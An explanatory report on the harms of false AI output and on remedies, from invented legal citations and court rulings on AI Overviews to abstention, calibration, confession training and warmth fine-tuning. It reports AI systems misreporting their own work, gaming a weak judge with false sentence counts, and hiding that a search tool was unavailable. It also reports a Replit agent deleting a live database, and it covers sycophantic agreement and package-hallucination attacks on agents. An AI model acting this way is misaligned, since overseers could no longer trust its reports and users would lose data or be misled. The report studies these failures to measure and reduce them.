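Robert reports that cases have been falling during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools. The decline may be real, but delays in finding cases could explain much of it. These figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 250 older cases since. He will probably add more cases to the recent quarters too. The slower pace of additions since October is better evidence of a decline, though it covers only six weeks.

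If the number of cases is falling, the rate per AI-assisted filing is probably falling faster, because more lawyers now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Errors that are harder to catch may also be replacing invented cases. In the HalluHard tests, web search removed most invented references but left many claims that the real sources cited for them did not support. A court clerk can find an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to learn that it doesn't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal claims in place. A database that depends on courts noticing errors will tend to miss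 such errors.

Among the US entries, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, since many decisions end in a warning. Readers can't use the database to rank AI products, because about four-fifths of the lawyer entries don't identify the tool. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it may also be the tool people use most.

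Products sold to lawyers also appear in the record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. The database can't provide such rates because it lacks a denominator, but the study's rates describe older versions of the tools.

### What the penalties measure

In 2023, a New York federal court decided *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made invented citations famous. A lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents for a client's injury claim against an airline, and a colleague signed and filed the brief without checking them. At least six of the decisions the brief cited did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the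 lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

ChatGPT produced the falsehoods, but Castel penalized the lawyers largely because they had failed to check them and then defended them. Later courts have taken the same approach. The largest US penalty involving a lawyer in Vaquill's data is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Voss, the briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they had been cited to support was a cover-up. A large fine therefore reflects how badly people behaved after an error as much as how harmful the error was.

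Most of the recorded sums are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and some of these figures include the other side's legal fees. Losing the case can cost far more. In Maine in 2023, a court dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited invented cases, and imposed costs. In an Australian appeal the same year, another self-represented litigant cited fictitious authorities, but the judges found no merit in his grounds, so he would probably have lost anyway. Both cases are in the same database, but hallucination clearly changed the outcome only in Maine.

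Consultants have had similar problems. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review that contained invented academic references and an invented quotation. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the review, published a corrected version and said the recommendations still stood. The documented harm was therefore payment for unreliable work rather than a bad policy. But a reader might reasonably ask how much the references had supported the recommendations if removing them left the recommendations unchanged.

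In *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…*, Hale (2026) reported a similar failure in June 2026 and relayed a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are increasing. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Health advice and harms of other kinds

One of the best-documented medical cases appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital believing his neighbor was poisoning him, and doctors there treated him for bromide poisoning for three weeks.

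The doctors who wrote up the case could not see the man's conversation, so they don't know exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an old version what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a statement that was true in one setting but dangerous in another. Such a statement could pass a test that checks only whether each sentence is true.

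One case can show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is. Courts publish their decisions, whereas medical records are private and a patient who recovers at home may leave no record. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that few people are harmed. The medical-decision trial by Bean and colleagues gives better evidence of how often chatbots fail to help, although its participants were not really ill.

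Many reported harms from chatbots have little to do with factual error. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, but also that it encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI defends its protections for younger users, and no court has ruled on the claims.

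Harms from deployed systems can be sorted by whether correct facts would have prevented them. Correct facts would have protected someone who took the wrong dose of tarvexol on a chatbot's advice. But a chatbot can encourage a suicidal person to act without saying anything false, and a model with more knowledge would not necessarily behave better. Cases involving delusions fall in between. A chatbot that agrees that a user's neighbor is a poisoner has made a false statement, but perhaps because it tends to agree with users. If it rejects the same claim when asked neutrally, it failed through dishonesty rather than lack of knowledge.

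General lists of AI incidents mix hallucinations with other kinds of problems. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry on the allegation that OpenAI banned a user over violent chats but did not alert police before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. That allegation is about the company's conduct, so including it would inflate the hallucination count.

The public record shows that false or misleading answers have contributed to a lost case, a six-figure penalty and a serious poisoning. It does not show how often such harms occur, and only the court filings form a series long enough to suggest a trend.

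### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overview is a model-written summary shown above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps and other supposed tricks, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

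The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information, and the publishers went to court.

On May 28, 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) held Google directly responsible. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information and so was liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. German courts give ordinary search engines this protection because the internet would be unusable without them and they can't check every page they link to.

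The judges found that neither reason applied to the overview, since people can search without it and Google can compare its text with the pages behind it. The overview was also Google's own statement, because it answered the question in its own words and structure and gave advice. Above all, it failed what was in effect a groundedness test, because it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

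Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it by further research. It added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims that the overview had invented.

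The court issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating eight of the ten claims the main publisher had listed. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, and it must also pay 80% of the court costs. The court awarded no damages, so its judgment doesn't establish how many people saw the overview or how much business the publishers lost. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the ruling was not final in June and that Google said it would appeal.

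The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained, so the judgment is narrower than headlines about liability for every hallucination suggest. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter most in practice, because the court did not limit it to obvious violations. Deleting one bad answer may not be enough. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court saw a continuing risk of repetition because the system could generate similar text again.

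Four days later, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favor in a trademark case over AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court found that users would see this as information from other websites, not as Google's own advertising. Grünecker considers the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that treating every summary as the provider's statement could lead to excessive blocking. But the facts of the two cases also differed, since the Berlin overview largely matched its sources and linked each statement to one, while the Munich overview invented connections. Providers can therefore reduce their risk under either ruling by keeping summaries grounded.

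### Defamation cases in the United States

US courts have so far decided less. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that the court relied on OpenAI's warnings about inaccuracy and on the user's admission that he had not believed the output. The German judges considered how an average user would understand the overview and gave no weight to whether a particular reader believed it. German law also allowed them to grant an injunction without finding Google at fault.

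Other plaintiffs say that false output reached people who did believe it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reports that customers canceled contracts afterwards and that the company is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. The company will still have to show that customers left because of the false statement. A cancellation message that mentions the supposed lawsuit would be much stronger evidence of this than a drop in sales.

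In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of former FBI operative James Keene's suit against Google proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. He also alleges that Google kept publishing false claims about him for more than a year, long after he complained. If he proves this, his case will show that correcting one answer does not reliably remove a falsehood.

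In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation case brought by the activist Robby Starbuck. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge would not rule out, before seeing evidence, that Google's AI can "review and understand its own programming". A chatbot can hallucinate about itself as it can about anything else, so that theory will need support from Google's own records. Both rulings let the plaintiffs continue without deciding whether Google is liable.

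### When an agent acts on a falsehood

A chatbot's false answer causes harm when a person believes it, but an agent can act on its own errors. This can happen with software packages, the bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. An agent that installs the package it recommended then runs the attacker's code.

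Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, which helps an attacker choose a name to register. Those models are now obsolete, and the newer HalluHard failure rates for programming don't show whether invented packages have become rarer because they also count invented functions.

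Agents also misreport their own work. In August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of ChatGPT conversations that its o3 model misrepresented its reasoning or actions in 4.8% of responses, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These figures cover more than false claims of finished work, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. If the 2.1% rate carried over to agent tasks, a developer who gives an agent 50 tasks a day would get about one misreport daily.

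An incident from July 2025 shows why an agent's mistaken action and its false report need separate entries. The investor Jason Lemkin said an agent from the software company Replit had deleted his live database and then told him he could not restore it. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. The false report did not cause the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent if he had believed it.

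Errors can also build up when several agents work in sequence. If each of 20 steps had a 1% chance of adding a false statement and nobody corrected these errors, about 18% of jobs would end with at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). A check that caught nine in ten of them would reduce that to about 2%.

Later agents may correct earlier ones, however. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) by running 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split each of the 1,250 answers into individual claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and combined the result with a language model's judgment to give each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

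| Chains of three agents | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by more than a third, which Jamshidi and colleagues describe as attenuation, but accuracy also fell, by two points. The score clearly doesn't measure the share of false claims, since a first answer with 79% accuracy could not have 42% false claims. One of the paper's formulas gives a positive score even to a claim that exactly matches a reference fact. The last agents may have written text that resembled the reference facts more closely without getting more of them right.

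Accuracy matters more to someone who will act on the final answer, and two rounds of revision did not improve it. The agents in this design could check answers only against the question and one another's answers, so the result is weak evidence about a chain in which one agent runs the code or opens the source. Anyone who deploys such a chain can test it by planting a known error in the first agent's output and recording which later agent corrects it and whether any agent acts on it before then.

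## Reducing false statements and counting the cost

Developers can reduce false statements by adding knowledge to a model, letting it retrieve sources, training it to abstain, having it express uncertainty, or having it verify an answer before giving it. More knowledge and better search have brought large measured gains. Abstention also cuts errors, but models are poor at identifying their own mistakes, so it removes many correct answers too. Pushing a model toward truth can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests, and training it to be friendly can make it less accurate.

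### Adding knowledge

A model that has never stored the maximum dose of tarvexol can't state it reliably. Developers add facts mainly by training larger models on more and better text. On AA-Omniscience, the share of questions the leading model answered incorrectly fell from about 31% in November 2025 to 12% in December 2026, largely because the newer model had stored more of the answers.

This remedy does little for facts that training text rarely mentions, and nothing for facts that change after training ends. It is also unnecessary when a model already has the fact but fails to produce it. For such errors, Kim and colleagues expect simple fixes to work, such as rewording the prompt or changing how randomly the model picks its words. An assessor should therefore run the team's rephrasing test before asking for more training.

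### Retrieving sources

Search supplies facts that a model never stored, including recent ones. In the HalluHard tests, search halved the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, but the model still cited real sources that did not support many of its claims.

Yona and colleagues argue that search solves a storage problem but creates a control problem, because the model now has to decide when to search and which information to rely on. A model with no sign that its tarvexol dose is out of date won't look it up. A model that searches for everything wastes time and money, as search agents did in several studies they cite. A model that always defers to web pages will repeat a dangerous dose of 80 mg from a page even if its memory gives 40 mg.

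Tests that grade only the final answer can hide these weaknesses, since a model may score well just because the search engine returned a good page. Yona and colleagues would penalize an agent for looking up facts it already has in memory, or for relying on a source that contradicts those facts, even when the answer is right. The second penalty needs care because the source may be newer than the model's training data.

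Search can also fail outright. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that requires search while the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the model's final message doesn't disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Any company that deploys a model with search can run the same test by switching the tool off.

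### Training a model to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a small set of examples that pair questions it gets wrong with refusals and leave its correct answers unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested this on two types of error. In the first, the answer has little connection with anything the model has learned about the subject, such as a made-up birthplace for someone it barely recognizes. In the second, the answer draws on a real association, such as the city where a scientist worked instead of the city where she was born.

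Each training run used 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. After training on unconnected errors, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to mistaken associations. When trained on mistaken associations instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that led to them. The researchers attribute this to the model's internal signals during these errors, which depend so heavily on the subject that the model can't learn a common pattern. Abstention training may therefore be least effective against the errors that sound most plausible.

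Training examples also go out of date, because they stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes as training continues. Yona and colleagues point out that teaching a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has stored makes it express false doubt, while teaching it to assert a fact it hasn't stored makes it express false confidence.

### How many correct answers abstention discards

A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more errors but also more correct answers. How many correct answers are lost depends on discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. AUROC measures this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

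Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 75% were right. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from a distribution that favored high values, and scores for the wrong answers from one that favored low values. The two distributions overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then adjusted the scores to make them almost perfectly calibrated, and raised the confidence threshold for giving an answer until only 5% of all questions received a wrong one. That threshold also withheld 52% of the right answers, a loss that bad calibration can't explain.

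The table converts their percentages into outcomes per 100 questions.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions unanswered | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no abstention) | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | About 28% |
| 0.95 | At least 71 | 5 | At most 24 | Under 5% |

At 0.71, the model loses 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, or about two for each error. That is worthwhile on average only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which is easily true for drug doses but not for film dates. At 0.85, the model loses about one right answer for each wrong one it avoids.

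Yona and colleagues cite published results that include an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a best score of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. They know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that depend heavily on stored knowledge. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

The 5% target is also more lenient than it sounds, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. In the 0.71 case, a user sees 41 answers for every 100 questions, and 5 of those answers (12%) are wrong. If the target were instead 5% of the answers the user sees, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers under the same distributions. That figure depends on the assumed distributions at very high confidence, so it suggests that the loss could be large but doesn't reliably predict its size.

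AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers are lost. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its AUROC is also 0.85, but it reaches the 5% target by rejecting 10% of right answers, not 28%. For this reason, Yona and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole curve, showing how many right answers are kept at each level of remaining error. A developer can always cut errors by raising the threshold, so a better method is one that keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

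In a plot of results on SimpleQA Verified from 2025, no model combined high accuracy with few errors. Google has since come closer with Gemini 4 Carbon. An assessor could estimate how many correct answers Carbon misses by abstaining by telling it to answer every question and counting the additional correct answers.

### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

A model that withholds its doubtful answers also withholds the correct ones among them. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 100 answers, each with 60% confidence. Withholding them all avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. Yona and colleagues would have the model give all 100 and express doubt about each. They call this "faithful uncertainty", and it requires the wording of an answer to match the model's internal confidence in it.

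To measure confidence, a researcher asks the same question repeatedly and finds the share of responses that do not contradict the answer. To measure the wording's decisiveness, another language model estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by how the response expresses it. Then:

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

Suppose a model answers 40 mg in six out of ten attempts at the tarvexol question and contradicts that answer in the other four, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "The maximum is 40 mg" and this reads as 95% certain, the gap is 0.35 and the answer's faithfulness is 0.65. If it writes "It is probably 40 mg, but I am not sure" and this reads as 60% certain, the answer's faithfulness is 1.

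A model could score well just because the test contained many questions on which it was confident, so researchers average the scores across confidence levels. On the adjusted scale, 0.5 means a model's wording has no relation to its confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so they could improve a lot.

This remedy does not address errors that a model makes consistently. A model that answers 60 mg every time, without hedging, gets a perfect faithfulness score even though the answer is dangerous.

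Yona and colleagues respond to several objections, including that work on uncertainty would divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two are complementary, and that developers already have strong incentives to add knowledge. This seems right, since a more knowledgeable model is easier to sell than one that is better at expressing doubt.

That commercial fact strengthens the next objection, that users prefer decisive answers. One reply is that a model need not hedge in creative work, and can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without cluttering a long response. This would irritate users less, but probably not remove the pressure on developers. In one of the reliance experiments, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the assistant.

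Other researchers think models already contain a usable signal of truth, and that better probes (tools for reading a model's internal activity) will find it. If they are right, models would become better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, and could abstain from wrong answers while withholding few correct ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal covers obscure facts, because existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions. They accept that the search is worthwhile, and nothing published so far rules out its success.

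They also describe practical difficulties. Post-training tends to make models overconfident, which erases some of the uncertainty they had after pretraining. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or the question is ambiguous, and users need different wording in each case. A model might also learn to express doubt when it isn't uncertain, for example by hedging whenever it sees a rare name. An assessor can test for this by asking about rare names that the model reliably gets right, since it shouldn't hedge on those.

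### Verifying before answering

In one common form of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them, and revises the draft. In another, a second model cross-examines the first. Both methods suit errors that the model makes despite having the right information. Separating the check from the draft helps because, as Kim and colleagues note, models tend to build on an early mistake to keep their text coherent.

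Measured gains are modest when the check adds no new evidence. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, answering twice, reduced errors but also lowered accuracy when the question stated no penalty. In the chains of three agents, two rounds of revision slightly lowered accuracy.

A model that always gives a dose as 60 mg will pass any consistency check, even if the dose is wrong. Checking a serious claim should therefore involve evidence from outside the model, such as the current leaflet for a dose or a test run for a program. This takes longer and costs more, so it makes most sense for the few claims in an answer that could cause lasting harm.

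### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get models to report their own failures. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, the confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the original answer.

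In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whether or not the counts were right, but its confession reported that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge that such tricks could fool. The model's answers got worse at meeting the real requirements, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all its failures.

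Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method works best for deliberate violations. A model that cheated can point to how it did so, and a judge can verify one admitted fault more easily than search an answer for every possible one, so telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. A model that made a sincere error has no such evidence to report.

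Yona and colleagues go further and conclude that confession training failed to carry over to hallucinations. OpenAI's own summary is more positive. It lists hallucination among the behaviors tested and says the model was very likely to confess to them, although an average over many tests could hide a poor result on one. Both accounts attribute almost all missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to the model not detecting its mistake. A model that treats 60 mg as the correct dose has no known error to report, but one that guessed 60 mg could list its doubt among the uncertainties.

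Confessions also come after the answer, so they prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. They would be most useful with agents. For example, when an agent reports that it has finished a backup, a user could request a confession and read it before erasing the original. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly about what it is asked and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

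### When a push toward truth weakens refusals

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more truthful can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They applied two published truthfulness methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Both methods adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. Its answers on TruthfulQA improved, but it also complied with more harmful requests.

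They then isolated a single direction in the model's internal activity that made false answers more likely, and pushed the model the opposite way. A mild push raised its TruthfulQA accuracy from 14.4% to 15.6%, and it still complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests. The strongest push raised accuracy to 26.1%, but the model then complied with 67% to 75% of harmful requests. A push that strong may also disturb a model in ways unrelated to truth.

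Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads contribute to both false statements and refusals, so training that suppresses them to reduce false statements also weakens refusals.

To fix this, they first train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activity of the shared heads into separate features. They then identify the features linked to refusal and, during fine-tuning, remove from each weight update the part that would alter them.

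Mahmoud and colleagues tested the remedy by fine-tuning the same model on harmless common-sense questions. A standard method raised compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark from 0.8% to 2.9%, while their method lowered it to 0.6%. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 75.1% with their method and 76.4% with the standard one. The remedy protected refusals well, but the model's score on TruthfulQA rose by less than two points. The experiment doesn't show that the remedy would work when a model is pushed strongly toward truth, which is what caused the worst damage. The remedy also requires training an autoencoder, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical at scale.

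A model that refuses less often is not necessarily more truthful. To illustrate the trade-off, the paper contrasts a refusal to discuss crime and race with a "truthful" response that lists crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which would almost never happen with real statistics, so they are probably invented.

### Training for warmth and approval

Accuracy can also suffer when developers train for something else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound friendlier. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then trained the models on the rewritten responses. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

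The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average for plain questions is 7.4. That is still substantial, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The increase is largest for people who are sad or already mistaken, and they may be the least likely to check the answers.

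Ibrahim and colleagues ran checks to rule out other explanations. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Warm models wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length still left an effect of 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than fine-tuning it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

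A likely reason is that people often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort, so a model that learns warmth from human text may also learn to agree. Training on user approval can also teach agreement if raters prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimizing for human preferences made models less accurate but seemingly more helpful. OpenAI withdrew a personality update to GPT-4o over similar concerns.

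Standard tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. A company that gives a model a friendly persona should therefore test it with that persona switched on, using questions in which the user sounds upset and suggests a wrong answer. The models in the experiment are old, though, and a developer that rewards both warmth and accuracy might avoid the conflict.

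### Reductions in recent models

OpenAI publishes the most detailed account of its recent progress. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the August update, compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The first set represents ordinary fact-heavy conversations, the second contains conversations in which users had reported errors, and the third covers medicine, law and finance. A language model with web access checked the answers for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

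OpenAI warns that these prompts are unusually hard, so the results don't show how often users see errors. The conversations with reported errors came from users of earlier models, so a new model might look better on them just because it makes its mistakes on other prompts. But Sol's similar gains on the other two sets suggest that most of its improvement is real.

The same update did worse on some other safety tests, which a buyer would not learn from the 60% figure alone. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's responses complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol also scored lower on gore and sexual content. However, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and the document does not link the lower test scores to the work on factuality.

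GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved in both factual accuracy and safety, so the conflict that Mahmoud and colleagues found in a small model is not inevitable. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on conversations with reported errors, especially when it reasoned very little. Astra also resisted attempts to get around its safeguards better than Sol did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, its factual gains were measured on only one set of prompts.

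*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than every earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. This comparison doesn't show how many errors remain.

The clearest sign of Google's gains is that its models' hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell sharply during 2026. This is stronger evidence than a developer's own comparison because Google did not choose the questions. But the test measures answers from memory, so it can't show whether Gemini reports its sources more accurately when it searches.

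## Setting priority against capability improvements

Recent models state fewer falsehoods than older ones, but their developers changed many things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from work on factuality and how much from general gains in capability. The difference matters to anyone dividing a budget, because if the next model will stop making an error anyway, a safety team's year of work on that error helps only until that model is released.

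### What capability work delivers unaided

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared existing models' results on general tests and safety tests. If models that do better on general tests also do better on a particular safety test, capability work probably improves that kind of safety without special effort. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

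They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its results had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and a model's value on it is its capability score:

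capability score = sum over all tests of (weight of the test × the model's rescaled result)

Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

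Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed rankings −100%.

The table shows some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative figure means safety got worse as capability rose.

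| Test | What a good score requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a popular misconception | 81.2% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

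The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on a broad knowledge test, not with the capability score. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked capability about as well as a capability test would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

The calibration result depends on the measure. The Brier score, a common alternative, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. A company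 could report a better Brier score for a new model when only the model's accuracy had improved.

Several of the same researchers used these results to propose a rule for setting priorities. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that safety researchers should leave the properties that rise with capability to capability researchers and work on those that don't, because those problems will still be there in future models. They add that once AI automates AI research, safety teams may get only a small share of computing power, too little to spend on making models smarter. By this rule, a safety team would leave factual knowledge alone and work on calibration and honesty.

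### Where the correlations can mislead

One of two readers who raised problems with the method in comments on the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have put more safety work into newer models. The correlation might reflect that work. If so, a team that took the correlation as a reason to stop safety work would be stopping the work that produced it. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal link, called them a practical starting point, and suggested comparing models built with the same mix of techniques.

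The other, nostalgebraist, asked about the size of the gains, which a correlation doesn't measure. If five models scored 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% on a safety test, in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but waiting for better models would barely improve the score.

The number of models matters too. Random rankings of five models would produce a correlation of 80% or more about once in 15 tries. A correlation that high would be very unlikely by chance with 26 models, though several came from the same families and are not independent evidence.

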